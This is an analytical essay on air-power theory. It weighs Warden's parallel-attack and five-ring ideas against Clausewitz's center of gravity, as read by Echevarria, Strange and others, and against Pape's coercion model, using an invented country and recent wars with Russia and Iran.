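Deptula explained the terms "serial" and "parallel" with electrical circuits. In a series circuit, the current passes through each bulb before it reaches the next, while in a parallel circuit it reaches all the bulbs at once. Earlier air campaigns were much like series circuits, because the attackers had to deal with warning radars, then control centers, airfields and missile sites before they could reach the targets they most wanted to hit.

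Like Warden, he credited precision and stealth with making such attacks possible. In the Second World War, the Allies spent seven months attacking Germany's ball-bearing and aircraft industries, five on transportation and six on oil. While they concentrated on one industry, the others recovered. Even in 1991, one early attack near Basra used 41 non-stealth planes against a single target, most of them to protect the eight that carried bombs. At about the same time, the planners sent 20 F-117 stealth aircraft against 28 targets.

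Deptula compared the first day of the 1991 war with the early bombing of Europe to show how much faster an attack could now be. The plan for the first 24 hours listed 152 separate targets, not counting Iraqi army units and missile sites. By his count, the American Eighth Air Force, flying from England, attacked 124 different targets over more than sixteen months, from August 1942 to the end of 1943. The difference in speed is striking, though the comparison is rough because it sets planned attacks against actual ones and counts a single building in Baghdad the same as a large factory.

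The claim has also grown over time. In his later account, Deptula extended it to the whole combined bomber offensive, which included the British, but gave no new count. Warden claimed that the coalition struck three times as many targets on the first day as the Eighth Air Force hit in Germany in all of 1943. This need not conflict with Deptula's original figure, which includes targets in occupied countries.

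Deptula believed that the attacks came too fast for Iraq to repair the damage, adapt to it or find alternatives, although analysts have disputed how much damage the attacks did. His account also shows that the first blow was not enough. After the lights went out in Baghdad, the planners kept attacking the electrical system at what he called "maintenance levels", much like the steady rate in the model. Such a rate is hard to keep up when aircraft cannot always fly. According to a wartime briefing he cites, only 11 of the first 23 days were effective flying days. At that proportion, an attacker who needed an average of eight hits a day would have to make about 17 on each effective flying day.

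### Speed and friction

Warden believed that, with parallel attack, war no longer had to work as Clausewitz had described. Clausewitz saw war as a continuous interaction, in which each side responds to the other. He used "friction" for the accidents, delays and mistakes that make simple things difficult in war. He also described a culminating point, at which an attacker has used up so much strength that going further risks defeat. Warden told Fadok that these ideas were "a function of serial war and the imprecision of weapons", though he thought they accurately described earlier wars.

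Warden's reasoning is easiest to follow for the culminating point. An army that advances for weeks loses soldiers, outruns its supplies and meets fresh reserves. If the attacker does most of the damage on the first night, there is no long advance to wear it down. Parallel attack also denies the enemy time to react. Accurate weapons reduce friction because crews no longer have to return repeatedly to targets they have missed.

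Fadok objected that the theory describes action by one side against an "unresponsive enemy". Warden answered that an enemy under parallel attack would have no chance to respond. Fadok accepted that this was possible in theory but found a war without reaction or friction hard to imagine. He argued that if human nature controls war more than technology does, war will remain unpredictable however fast the attacker moves.

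Warden's answer is convincing for the first few hours. In the model, no repair crew could save the system on the first day. His answer is less convincing for the following week, when the survivors can improvise and the attacker has to find out what they have done. A large simultaneous attack also creates friction. Hundreds of crews have to arrive on time, and a mistake in the target list affects the whole plan before anyone can correct it. The enemy can also prepare for this kind of attack before the war begins.

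### How an enemy could prepare

Szafranski, in his essay in Schneider and Grinter, thought that a clever enemy would do that. He also denied that the attacks of January 1991 were simultaneous, because the first ones had to go against Iraq's air defenses, and he held that a serial attack compressed into a short time is still serial. But he conceded that compression might have the same effect as a simultaneous attack. In the model it does, since the system fails whether the 100 hits come in one minute or over a day.

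Szafranski's objection to fixed plans is stronger. A society under attack changes as it struggles to preserve itself, so it soon differs from the enemy that planners studied before the war. He argued that the order assigning aircraft to targets took so long to prepare that it always directed them against a system that no longer existed. The enemy can also force the attacker to change the plan, as Iraq did when its mobile Scud missiles drew aircraft away from other targets. Some airmen considered the missiles militarily insignificant, but Szafranski thought that they could have broken up the coalition and should have been a priority from the beginning.

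He described five ways to defeat a parallel attack:

- Replace large installations with many small or mobile ones, and mix them with civilian buildings.
- Acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons on mobile launchers, which may deter the attacker altogether.
- Put whatever cannot move deep underground, preferably beneath something like a school.
- Plan in advance how the system will change its form after an attack.
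- Use propaganda, terrorism and computer viruses against the attacker, beginning before the war.

Szafranski acknowledged that some of these measures were illegal as well as risky. Several work because they break the repair model's assumptions. Small, mobile installations give the attacker more points to hit, and hidden ones never get onto the target list.

As an example of a planned change, he suggested that a country whose power stations were under attack might shut off all visible electricity, making it hard for the attacker to tell which attacks had worked. Deptula reported something similar from 1991, when some Iraqi managers shut down their power plants to avoid attack. Deptula counted this as a success because it caused the blackout without risking aircrews, though managers can also turn an undamaged plant back on.

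Warden thought that Iraq, with its heavy protection and many backups, might have been the best-prepared country in the world, so a method that worked there would probably work elsewhere. Szafranski thought that Iraq was small and weak, and he doubted that the method would suit large countries. In the model, a country with ten times as many vital points would require 1,000 hits on the first day, or 10,000 weapons if each target had ten aimpoints. Warden's estimate of a few hundred vital targets would solve this problem if it applied to every country, but he offered no count for a country the size of China.

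The United States had prepared to attack a very large country, the Soviet Union, all at once. Its nuclear war plan assigned weapons to leaders, nuclear forces, other military targets and industry. Szafranski regarded parallel attack as essentially the same design without the nuclear weapons. He reported that a historian on the Gulf War Air Power Survey had noticed that Instant Thunder resembled the nuclear plan. Air Force officers told the historian that parallel war was an Air Force idea, while the nuclear plan was a joint one. Szafranski put the cost of preparing for the nuclear attack at trillions of dollars over several decades, and he suspected that a conventional version against a large country might cost as much.

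### Quick blows and long campaigns

Another Air Force colonel, Pietrucha (2015), argued in the War on the Rocks article *The Five-Ring Circus* that the search for a quick, decisive blow had crowded out interdiction. Interdiction means attacking an enemy's supplies and movements anywhere between the raw materials and the front.

His best example of successful interdiction is the war against Japan. After September 1943, Allied attacks stopped more than 70 percent of the oil Japan shipped from the East Indies, and an average of 91 percent over the last 15 months of the war. The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that the loss of imports alone would have cut Japanese war production to 40 to 50 percent below its 1944 peak by August 1945. Interdiction achieved less in Korea. A Chinese division needed only 60 tons of supplies a day, compared with 500 for an American one, and air attacks never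 starved the Communist armies. But after 1950 those armies could not sustain an offensive for more than nine days.

These cases show that a long campaign can work, but not that Warden's theory made the Air Force neglect such campaigns. Pietrucha's own account of the 2003 invasion of Iraq describes very heavy attacks on Iraqi ground units and road traffic from the first day. He also applied different standards, crediting interdiction for weakening an army but counting attacks on the inner rings as successful only if they made a state collapse.

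The Japanese case is still a problem for Warden, because oil is one of his organic essentials and the Allies cut it off without parallel attack. In a 1952 article on the Pacific war, the American naval officer J. C. Wylie called such a strategy cumulative, meaning that many small, separate successes add up until they become critical. Japan could not replace its tankers as fast as it lost them. In the model, five hits a day never disable the system because every point returns after ten days. If the points never return, the same rate disables it on day 16.

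## The Clausewitzian objection: a center of gravity is not a target

Parallel attack can work only if planners choose the right points to hit. Warden called these points centers of gravity, a term he took from Clausewitz's *On War*, published posthumously in the 1830s. Many students of Clausewitz object that Warden kept the term but dropped the reasoning behind it. Clausewitz expected a blow at the center of gravity to bring down the whole enemy because the center holds the enemy together. A refinery may be important, easy to hit and slow to repair, but if it doesn't hold the enemy together, its loss may hurt the enemy without causing a collapse.

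### The mechanical image

In physics, an object's center of gravity is the point at which its weight balances. Clausewitz applied the idea to armies in *Defence of a Theatre of War*, a chapter in Book Six of *On War*. He reasoned that a victory has more effect when it defeats more troops, so the attacker should strike where most of the enemy's forces have gathered, which he compared to the center of gravity.

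Clausewitz wrote that the forces of a state or an alliance have a certain unity, and that the idea of a center of gravity applies only where the parts depend on one another. The closer the connection, the further the effect of a blow will spread. If an army consists of five bands with separate leaders and supplies, beating the largest still leaves four to fight.

In Book VIII, on planning a whole war, Clausewitz extended the idea beyond the battlefield. He told planners to keep the dominant characteristics of both sides in mind. Out of these, in the standard English translation, comes "the hub of all power and movement, on which everything depends." The attacker should direct every available force against it. His examples vary a good deal:

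- For Alexander the Great and Frederick the Great, it was their own army.
- In a state divided by factions, it is usually the capital.
- For a small state that relies on a stronger one, it is the protector's army.
- In an alliance, it is the members' shared interest.
- In a popular uprising, it is the chief leader and public opinion.

Clausewitz did not think a fixed list could identify an enemy's center of gravity, because the same place can be decisive in one war and unimportant in the next. He believed taking Paris in 1792 would probably have ended the war with revolutionary France for a time, even with the French armies unbeaten. In 1814, the fall of Paris was decisive only because Napoleon's army had already dwindled away. In 1805, Napoleon held Vienna and most of Austria but could not get peace until he won the battle of Austerlitz. Whatever the center was, Clausewitz thought destroying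 the enemy's army was the surest way to begin. Warden strongly disagreed, because he considered fighting the army at best a means to an end.

An attacker facing several enemies should try to find one whose defeat would defeat the rest. Clausewitz thought this was nearly always possible. Where it was not, he said, the attacker had to treat the conflict as two or more separate wars and could not usually expect to overthrow every enemy.

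### Echevarria's reading

Antulio Echevarria's *Clausewitz's Center of Gravity* (2003) is the most influential modern account of what Clausewitz meant. Echevarria, then a lieutenant colonel at the US Army War College, went back to the German text and found that the standard translation had removed much of the physics. It also made centers of gravity sound like "sources" of strength, a word Clausewitz never used for them.

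Echevarria used the example of a soldier to explain the difference. When the soldier stands still, his center of gravity is roughly behind his navel. It rises if he lifts his arms and shifts if he puts on a pack. His strength comes from his muscles, brain and weapons, none of which is his center of gravity, but he needs his balance to use any of them. The center is therefore neither a strength nor a weakness, though an opponent may be able to reach it and knock him over.

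On this reading, the center of gravity in war is a focal point that holds the enemy's system together and gives it direction. Echevarria's best evidence is Clausewitz's criticism of Napoleon's campaign of February 1814. Napoleon beat the Prussians under Blücher, then turned away to fight the Austrian army under Schwarzenberg, and finished off neither. Clausewitz thought he should have kept attacking Blücher, whose enterprising spirit pulled the other allies along. Blücher had fewer troops than Schwarzenberg, so Clausewitz must have had something other than size in mind.

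On Echevarria's reading, an enemy whose parts are too loosely connected has no center of gravity, and planners who assume there is one will pick whatever looks most important. The concept also applies only to wars that aim at the enemy's complete defeat. Echevarria held that planners should not have looked for a center of gravity in 1991, when the coalition wanted to expel Iraq from Kuwait and reduce its offensive power. They could have worked directly from those aims to identify the Iraqi forces they had to beat.

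Clausewitz's own text partly explains why others read him differently. Lee (1999), in *Center of Gravity or Center of Confusion*, distinguished readers who rely on Book VI, and so look for the main enemy army, from those who rely on the broader account in Book VIII. Lee, a major in Singapore's air force, preferred Book VIII because Clausewitz had called Book VI only a sketch and died before he could revise it. Echevarria later went further in *Attacking Russia's Center of Gravity* (2026), arguing that Clausewitz had confused the center of gravity with the center of mass in Book VI, as scientists of his day sometimes did. The center of mass is where troops are most concentrated. At Waterloo that was Napoleon's Old Guard, assembled for its last assault, while the French center of gravity was Napoleon, who left the Guard's remaining battalions to cover his escape.

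Echevarria's reading is persuasive as an account of Clausewitz's text, but it is hard to use. He suggested that al-Qaeda's center of gravity was the hatred of apostasy (the abandonment of Islam) that united its cells, rather than Osama bin Laden. Many people must have shared that hatred without joining a cell, so something else must also have held the organization together. In *Clausewitz's Center of Gravity Legacy* (2012), Echevarria criticized Clausewitz for offering no objective way to find a center of gravity. Clausewitz relied on the commander's judgment, and experienced commanders may disagree.

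### What Warden changed

Clausewitz wanted planners to trace the enemy's power back to as few centers of gravity as possible, ideally one. Warden looked for them in every ring and thought a state might have a few hundred vital targets. Echevarria complained that Warden had found so many centers that he reduced the concept to absurdity.

The number of centers of gravity matters because a commander who identifies only one knows what to leave alone. In the Gulf War, according to Echevarria, General Schwarzkopf saw three Iraqi centers of gravity: Saddam Hussein, the elite Republican Guard, and Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. General Horner's air command had twelve, all of them categories of targets, including railroads and ports. Lee quotes Eliot Cohen, who directed the Gulf War Air Power Survey, as saying that the confusion had real consequences because commanders struggled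 over which targets should come first.

Warden's 1988 definition also moved the center of gravity from where the enemy is powerful to where it is most vulnerable. Clausewitz told the attacker to seek out the heart of the enemy's power, which may be the best-defended thing the enemy has, and risk everything to hit it. Their examples involving Alexander show the difference. For Clausewitz, Alexander's center of gravity was his army, because his career would have ended if it had been destroyed. Warden's example was the Persian navy's ports, but the Persian empire fought on after losing them, until Alexander beat its main army in the field.

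Warden's most important change was to treat the center of gravity as an object rather than a connection. He needed places for aircrews to hit, and an alliance's shared interest has no physical location. Suppose that in Ardia, the invented country from the example in which planners settled on three transformers, the army, the ministries and the ports work together because the elders of the large clans have agreed to back the president. That agreement is the center of gravity in Echevarria's sense. Destroying the transformers would black out the capital, but Ardia could still act as one country if the agreement held.

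Warden was closer to Clausewitz than this comparison suggests. He put leadership at the center of his diagram because it directs everything else, much as Blücher directed the allied advance, and he wanted attacks on the other rings to influence the leaders. Clausewitz would also have approved of Warden's emphasis on speed. He wrote that a small jump is easier than a big one, but nobody crosses a wide ditch by jumping half of it first. He rejected the idea that half an army could achieve in two years what the whole could achieve in one, since delay tends to help the losing side.

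### The term in American doctrine

Warden was one of many American officers revising the concept of the center of gravity in the 1980s. A paper on The Forge, an Australian military education site, traces the US Army's interest to its search for new ideas after Vietnam, which coincided with the 1976 translation of *On War*. That translation doesn't really discuss the concept until 485 pages in. A contributor to The Cove, another Australian military site, suspects that more people know the term than have read what Clausewitz wrote about it.

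The Army's 1986 field manual, *Operations*, described the center of gravity as the key to all operational design, meaning the planning of campaigns. As Echevarria recounts, the manual applied the term to geographic features, supply lines and the boundaries between army groups. Critics complained that by this standard the term could mean anything worth attacking. The other services then wrote their own definitions, which Echevarria and Lee collected.

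| Doctrine | Year | Center of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Marine Corps | 1989 | A critical vulnerability, not a source of strength |
| Army | 1993 | The enemy's source of strength |
| Navy | 1994 | Something the enemy must have to go on fighting; there can be only one |
| Joint (all services) | 1995 | Characteristics, capabilities or locations that give a force freedom of action, strength or will to fight |
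| Marine Corps | 1997 | Any important source of strength, as distinct from a critical vulnerability |
| Joint | 2011 | A source of power that provides strength, freedom of action or will to act |

The Marine Corps reversed its position on the center of gravity within eight years. Echevarria thought each service had found in Clausewitz what suited its own way of fighting. The Army expected to face a large enemy force, so it looked for the enemy's strongest force. The smaller Marine Corps looked for weak places, and the Air Force looked for targets to bomb. Warden's version fits this pattern, so it is unfair to single him out for misreading Clausewitz.

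Joint doctrine did not settle the matter. Dixon's *Clausewitz, Center of Gravity, and the Confusion of a Generation of Planners* cites a 2009 joint intelligence manual that used the intervention in Somalia as its model case. The manual identified six parties with three or four centers of gravity each, which makes at least 18, too many for a commander to concentrate on. Mitchell's *Can Clausewitz's "Center of Gravity" Survive the Digital Age?* (2026) says that by 2020 joint planners were working with a list of twelve characteristics. Under that list, a center of gravity could exist at every level of war, be largely intangible at the highest level, and change from one phase of an operation to the next.

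At the Air Command and Staff College, where Warden had been commandant a few years earlier, Lee watched groups of officers try to name the centers of gravity in a historical campaign. Instructors gave each group the same documents, but there were as many disagreements as groups. Echevarria cites officers who had seen planning teams argue for hours or days until the strongest personality won.

### Strange's chain

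Joseph Strange, who taught Marine officers, offered a way to discipline these arguments in 1996. He separated the center of gravity from the weak points through which an attacker can reach it, and connected them in four steps:

- The center of gravity is what the enemy mainly relies on.
- A critical capability is something the center can do that matters to the outcome.
- A critical requirement is something the center needs in order to do it.
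- A critical vulnerability is a requirement, or part of one, that is weak or open to attack.

This removed the contradiction between the Army's definition of a center of gravity as a strength and the early Marine Corps's definition of it as a vulnerability. An armored force may be too strong to attack directly and still depend on a badly defended supply route. The chain also improves on Warden's procedure, because planners have to explain how the center of gravity depends on each target. In Ardia they would have to name a capability of the army that depends on the three transformers. Since army headquarters has its own diesel generators, they might not find one.

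But the chain starts from a center of gravity that someone has already chosen, so two planners studying Ardia's occupation of a neighboring province could both apply the chain correctly and recommend entirely different attacks.

| Step | First planner | Second planner |
|---|---|---|
| Center of gravity | The armored corps in the province | The president |
| Critical capability | Holding the province against a counterattack | Keeping army, ministries and ports obedient |
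| Critical requirement | Fuel, which comes by rail | The clan elders' support |
| Critical vulnerability | One tunnel on the railway | The elders' money in foreign banks |
| Action | Bomb the tunnel | Freeze the accounts |

These planners may agree on every fact, but the first thinks the war is about whether Ardia can hold the province, and the second thinks it is about whether the president can sustain the attempt. They can't tell from the chain which of them is right, and they might do best to both close the tunnel and freeze the accounts.

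Strange had the same difficulty with a real war. Dixon reports that Strange named the Republican Guard as Iraq's center of gravity in both 1991 and 2003. In a 2004 article, Strange wrote that in the second war it was more likely the Fedayeen, irregular fighters who attacked the invading troops and their supply lines. Dixon asks how planners could find the right answer in advance if the inventor of the method was still unsure afterward. Strange's change of mind confirms that the hardest step, identifying the center of gravity, comes before the chain starts. It does not discredit the chain itself, which would have worked as well for the Fedayeen.

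Another of Dixon's examples is weaker. Air Force doctrine illustrated the chain with Germany in the Second World War, treating industry as the center of gravity and ball bearings, oil and rail yards as its vulnerabilities. Dixon objects that ball-bearing plants cannot have been a center of gravity because bombing them did not bring down the German war machine, but the doctrine had called them only a vulnerability. The raids suggest that ball bearings were less of a vulnerability than the planners thought. They do not show whether industry was the right center of gravity.

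Dale Eikmeier, a retired Army colonel, tried to fix the first step. He had complained in 2010 that planners agreed a center of gravity had tremendous value but did not really know what it was. His 2016 definition, which Mitchell considers possibly the most precise anyone has proposed, makes it "the primary entity that inherently possesses the critical capabilities to achieve the objective." An entity has to do something. The railway in Ardia cannot hold a province, so it can only be a requirement. A boundary or a hilltop cannot hold one either. The definition also makes the center of gravity depend on the enemy's objective. If Ardia's objective is to hold the province, the armored corps is the center of gravity and the first planner was right. If the planners disagree about Ardia's objective, they will still disagree about its center of gravity.

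### Boyd and the links between centers

John Boyd, the fighter pilot whose ideas Fadok compared with Warden's, proposed striking the vulnerable connections that allow a large center of gravity to exist. It would then break up into many smaller ones that no longer cooperate. He made this proposal in *Patterns of Conflict*, a briefing he revised until 1986, where he also criticized Clausewitz for sending the attacker against the enemy's densest mass of troops.

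For Boyd, the connections included trust and a shared understanding of events as well as radios and roads. His attacker in Ardia might jam the armored corps' communications, feed its commanders contradictory reports and persuade two of the clans that a third is negotiating a separate peace. The tanks and the elders would all survive, but they would stop acting together.

Boyd was arguing with the Clausewitz of Book VI. He has more in common with the Clausewitz whom Echevarria describes, since both look for whatever makes the enemy's parts act as one. But Echevarria's Clausewitz looks for one focal point, which may be a person, and hits it with everything available. Boyd expected to cut many links, and to keep cutting them as the enemy tried to reconnect.

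Boyd's method has the same drawback as paralysis. If the pieces can fight on alone, the attacker has turned one war into several, and nobody on the other side can agree to end them all. This may not matter if the pieces are too weak, as they would be if the armored corps ran out of fuel in a month. A network of small groups that feed and arm themselves would be harder to deal with, and it would have had few links to cut.

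### Repairing or abandoning the concept

Most Western armed forces still teach the center of gravity concept, and some writers want to keep it usable. *A COG Concept for Winning More Than Just Battles* (Barfoed, 2018) offers the most thorough revision. Barfoed, an officer on the Danish Air Staff, gives each side two centers of gravity at the highest level. The "will" center is whoever can change the policy, commands the resources and inspires people to fight. The "ability" center is the main instrument for carrying out the strategy.

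This resolves the argument between the two planners in Ardia. The president is the will center and the armored corps is the ability center, so each planner was half right. Barfoed also gives tests for identifying each center. If the president is only a figurehead for the clan elders, the elders are the will center. If Ardia could still hold the province after the corps was beaten, perhaps with local militias, the corps is not the ability center for that strategy.

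Barfoed tells planners to decide what condition they want each center of gravity to be in, and what they want to avoid. For example, they might limit damage to the enemy's army so that the country is not defenseless after the war. Before trying to remove a leader, they should identify the likely successors and ask whether each would be better. Warden's method did not include this step, though a careful staff could add it.

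Barfoed's repair departs further from Clausewitz. He accepts only entities as centers of gravity, so he rules out an alliance's cohesion, which was one of Clausewitz's examples, and would also rule out the hatred that Echevarria found at the center of al-Qaeda. Both become requirements of some other entity. This gives planners something definite to work on, but they may overlook an alliance's shared interest because no single person embodies it.

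Dixon would drop the term. He argues that armed forces and societies are dynamic systems, which have no fixed center, and that commanders who look for one stop noticing what does not fit. In his account, American leaders in 2003 concentrated on the Republican Guard and Baghdad and ignored the irregular fighters emerging elsewhere. Ben Zweibelson, a former US Army officer who writes on military planning, has also urged staffs to do without the concept. In *Stop Looking for the Center of Gravity*, Freedman (2014), a British historian of strategy, suggests that planners instead ask what position they want to reach.

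Mitchell argues that the concept of a center of gravity no longer fits modern war. He writes that before the industrial age, weapons had such short range that each side usually had one main force that anyone could identify. Modern forces fight on land, at sea, in the air, in space, in computer networks and across the electromagnetic spectrum, with backups in each. He would keep Strange's analysis of capabilities, requirements and vulnerabilities but stop asking planners to name a center of gravity.

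That is sensible advice for a staff that has spent three days arguing about a name. It is less convincing as a criticism of Clausewitz, because Mitchell takes the center of gravity to be the greatest concentration of strength. Longer-ranged missiles do not affect whether a president or an alliance's shared interest holds a war effort together. Mitchell suggests instead a separate analysis for each kind of environment at each of four levels of planning, which makes 24 analyses for the six environments he names. Planners would then have a long list of vulnerabilities across the enemy's whole system and no rule for ranking them, which is close to what critics dislike about the five rings.

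Other recent writers would keep the concept. In *The Primacy of COG Planning*, Kornatz (2016), a retired Navy captain, thought that long debates about Clausewitz were distracting planners from using it. *Perspektivy Clausewitzova těžiště* (Spišák, 2026), a Czech study of the concept's philosophy and doctrine, concluded that it remains a key part of campaign planning.

### Russia and Iran

Analysts disagree about centers of gravity in recent wars, as Lee's classmates did about those in the old campaigns. Echevarria lists rival candidates for Russia's center of gravity in its war with Ukraine: Vladimir Putin, the army, Putin's tacit bargain with the Russian public, Ukraine's cities and the Black Sea coast. He chooses Putin, who started the war and could stop it, and specifically Putin's perceptions and thinking. He rejects the cities and the coast because Russia wants them but they do not drive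 the war.

Echevarria nevertheless doubts that killing Putin would solve the problem, since a successor could carry on the war. He recommends making the war unwinnable, so that continuing it endangers Putin's hold on power. The advice is reasonable, but it does not fit his own definition, which says that a successful attack on a center of gravity would make the enemy collapse. If Russia could replace Putin and keep fighting, either something else holds the war effort together or the center of gravity is less decisive than Clausewitz thought. Echevarria applies the stricter standard to Ukraine, saying that President Zelensky was its center of gravity at the beginning, but that Western support is now the center because another leader could take his place.

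Analysts have also disagreed about Iran. In *Clausewitz on Operation Epic Fury*, Schmitt (2026), a scholar of the law of war, applies Clausewitz to the American campaign there and argues that the center of gravity depends partly on what the attacker wants. If the United States wanted to deny Iran nuclear weapons, the center was the stock of enriched uranium and the facilities for using it. Nobody outside Iran knew exactly where all the uranium was, so the United States could not attack this center. If it wanted to change the regime, the center was the Islamic Republic as a system of government, and killing its supreme leader left that system in place. Schmitt's main criticism is that Washington never settled on an aim, so its forces hit many important targets but no decisive ones.

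In *What Are Iran's Centers of Gravity and How Are They Being Attacked?* (2026), John Spencer, who studies urban warfare, applied Strange's chain to the same war and found one center of gravity. He began with the official American aims, which covered Iran's missiles, nuclear program, naval forces and allied militias. He then asked what enabled Iran to maintain all of these and to continue after being hit. His answer was the regime's "integrated ability to generate and sustain coercive power", which includes its leaders, security forces, industry, revenue and command networks.

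Spencer is right that a list of missiles and ships does not explain how Iran replaces them. But he defines the center of gravity so broadly that almost any military or industrial target in Iran would qualify. He approves of hitting production, command, sensors and leaders together, and a follower of Warden would have drawn up much the same plan without mentioning Clausewitz. By November, Schmitt judged in *The Iran War* (2026) that the United States had won nearly every engagement and was losing the war. That counts against the campaign, but it cannot show whether Iran had a center of gravity or which analyst had found it.

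### Whether Warden needs Clausewitz

The best defense of Warden is that he was designing a way to choose targets, which can work even if he misread Clausewitz. Echevarria concedes that the US military has no obligation to accept a concept from two centuries ago. If Warden had written "vital points" wherever he wrote "centers of gravity", his instructions to planners would have been the same. Nobody would then object that there were too many of them, or that he preferred weak points to strong ones because they are easier to attack.

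Echevarria gives this defense some support. He accepts that an attacker can defeat an enemy without finding its center of gravity. In 2012 he also warned that some enemies might keep striking after a fatal blow, as a spider's legs keep moving after it dies. He did not want the search for a center of gravity to stop planners from developing ways to hit many hostile elements at once, as Warden proposed.

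However, this defense leaves Warden without a reason to expect the whole enemy to fall, as he did. Clausewitz could expect it because the other parts depended on the center, but a list of vital points doesn't imply that dependence. Warden's definition of a strategic entity, an organization that directs and sustains itself, implies some unity but not how much. Ardia would meet the definition whether its armored corps went home after losing contact with the capital, waited for orders, or dug in and lived off the occupied province. The planners would have to study the corps and its commander to find out which was likely, whether or not they called the transformers a center of gravity.

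## The coercion theorists' objection: damage does not make leaders give in

Ardia's president could lose his transformers, his telephone exchanges and half his railways and still refuse to leave the province his army has occupied. He would withdraw only if he decided that the province was no longer worth holding. Pape (1996) concluded in *Bombing to Win* that damage to a country rarely persuades its government to give in, and that governments usually give in when they stop expecting to win.

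### From target to result

Pape thought every air strategy has four linked parts. The attacker uses force against certain targets, their loss sets off a process he called the mechanism inside the enemy country, and this process leads to a political change. Giulio Douhet, an Italian theorist of the 1920s, chose cities as targets and expected a popular revolt. Warden chose leaders and their communications, and Pape listed his mechanism as either a change of leadership or strategic paralysis.

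Air forces can easily measure damage and forget to ask whether it makes leaders give in. In 1945, American airmen considered the firebombing of Japanese cities a great success because they could count the burned acres. Pape thought the raids made little difference to the outcome, since the naval blockade had already shut down Japan's main industries. In his view, the bombers would have done more by mining the shipping lanes.

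Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, raised the same issue when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. Grieco took the aim to be regime change and asked what political mechanism would turn the bombing into a new government.

Pape sorted air campaigns into four strategies according to their targets and mechanisms.

| Strategy | Targets | Expected mechanism |
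|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Cities or the civilian economy | Suffering makes the government concede or the people revolt |
| Risk | Much the same, but attacked gradually | Fear of worse to come makes the government concede |
| Denial | Armed forces, their supplies and arms production | The government concludes that it cannot win |
| Decapitation | Leaders and their communications | New leaders concede, or the old ones lose control of their forces |

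The risk strategy comes largely from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that an attacker gets its leverage from damage it has not yet done. An attacker that destroys everything the enemy values loses that leverage, because it has nothing left to threaten.

Decapitation combines punishment and denial. An attacker may try to kill the leaders, help their domestic opponents overthrow them, or cut them off from their armed forces.

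### The leader's calculation

Pape expressed a government's choice as a formula:

R = B·p(B) − C·p(C)

R is the value of continuing to resist. B is the benefit the government hopes to keep or gain by resisting, usually territory, and p(B) is the probability of getting it. C is the cost the government may suffer by resisting, and p(C) is the probability of suffering it. Pape expected a government to concede when R falls below zero.

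Suppose Ardia's president values the province at 100 and thinks he has a 60 percent chance of keeping it. He also sees a 50 percent chance that the war will bring losses he values at 80. The attacker can try to change his mind in several ways.

| Situation | B | p(B) | C | p(C) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 0.6 | 80 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Attacker raises the cost by a quarter | 100 | 0.6 | 100 | 0.5 | 10 |
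| Attacker doubles the cost | 100 | 0.6 | 160 | 0.5 | −20 |
| Attacker makes the original cost certain | 100 | 0.6 | 80 | 1.0 | −20 |
| Attacker halves the chance of keeping the province | 100 | 0.3 | 80 | 0.5 | −10 |

If heavier bombing raises the cost to 100, the president still has a reason to fight on, but halving his chance of success makes him concede. Doubling the cost would also make him concede, so the formula alone does not favor denial. Pape's argument therefore depends on what an attacker with conventional weapons can change.

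He thought the attacker could do almost nothing to change B, because a government's attachment to territory comes from nationalism and from its need for security. C is also hard to raise far enough. The bombing of Japan, the deadliest campaign against civilians in Pape's survey, killed 900,000 of the country's 70 million people by his figures. Governments can evacuate cities, ration goods and find substitutes, and bombed civilians usually don't turn on their leaders. After the Second World War, American researchers found that 48 percent of people in heavily bombed German towns had trusted their national leaders, compared with 62 percent in towns that had not been bombed. Pape thought this difference was far too small to force a government to surrender.

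Raising p(C), the probability that the threatened damage will occur, achieves little in wartime, because the bombing has usually already convinced the government that the attacker will carry out its threats. If the attacker increases the damage slowly, the government gains time to adjust. It may also conclude that the attacker is restrained by its own domestic politics and will never inflict the worst damage.

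Denial has no such limit. If the president's chance of keeping the province falls to zero, R is −40, and it would be negative at any cost above zero. He then has no reason to bear costs that he was willing to accept for a chance of success.

This gives the planners in Ardia a reason to prefer the railway tunnel to the transformers. A blackout in the capital raises C somewhat, but the army has its own generators and can hold the province as well as before. Closing the tunnel stops the armored corps' fuel and reduces p(B). Pape likewise argued that in short wars, attacks on real power grids mainly punish civilians. On this analysis, attacking several of Warden's favorite targets amounts to punishment, whatever the planner intends. But the tunnel is also in one of Warden's rings, so a planner could use the rings to find it and Pape's formula to explain why it matters more than the transformers.

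Pape's best example is Vietnam. American aircraft hit nearly the same kinds of military targets in the North from 1965 to 1968 and again in 1972. In the earlier period, the Communist forces in the South were fighting a guerrilla war. They needed about 380 tons of supplies a day, and only about 34 tons came from the North, so bombing the supply system hardly affected them. In 1972, the North launched a conventional invasion that depended on heavy supplies. The bombing helped stop it, and the North accepted a cease-fire.

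### What surrender costs

A government that surrenders may lose more than the disputed territory, for example if the victor intends to remove it or kill its members. Pape discussed this in words, but the formula leaves it out. If we add this further loss as S, the president concedes only when R is below −S. If cutting off the fuel brings R down to −10, but he expects to be overthrown for losing the province and puts S at 15, he will keep fighting.

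This is a problem for Warden, who assumed that most leaders want to survive. Bombing a president's bunker and encouraging a coup makes resistance more dangerous for him, but may also convince him that surrender would be fatal. Grieco cites a study of thirty conflicts between the United States and weaker states from 1918 to 2003, in which coercion most often failed when American demands threatened the other state's survival.

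Parallel attack creates a further difficulty, because damage already done does not affect the president's decision. The attackers destroy Ardia's three transformers on the first night, and replacements take a year to arrive whether he withdraws or not. The blackout therefore gives him little reason to withdraw. The attackers can still threaten to destroy the replacements and anything else they have spared. Pape thought that ordinary conventional bombing was too slow for attackers to use up their threats in this way, but Warden wanted to do most of the damage at once.

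The war with Iran has shown how damage can fail to make leaders give in. In Michael Schmitt's analysis, as summarized in Small Wars Journal's *Strategic Attack on Iran* (2026), the opening strikes did immense damage, but Iran adapted. The United States could then threaten only more of the strikes Iran had already shown it could survive.

### Forty cases

Pape tested his theory on 33 strategic air campaigns between 1917 and 1991. In each, an attacker used or threatened bombing to make an opponent give up something important. He excluded cases where one side had a monopoly of force and cases where the target may not have understood the threat. When circumstances changed during a campaign, he counted it more than once, which gave him 40 cases. He rated how vulnerable the target's civilians and its military strategy were in each case, and counted coercion as successful if the target met the demands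 before its final defeat.

The theory correctly predicted 37 of the 40 outcomes. Four cases involved nuclear weapons, which Pape expected to work through the threat to civilians. In the other 36, the attacker's success rates were as follows.

| What was vulnerable | High or very high vulnerability | Medium or lower vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Military strategy | 12 of 15 | 0 of 21 |
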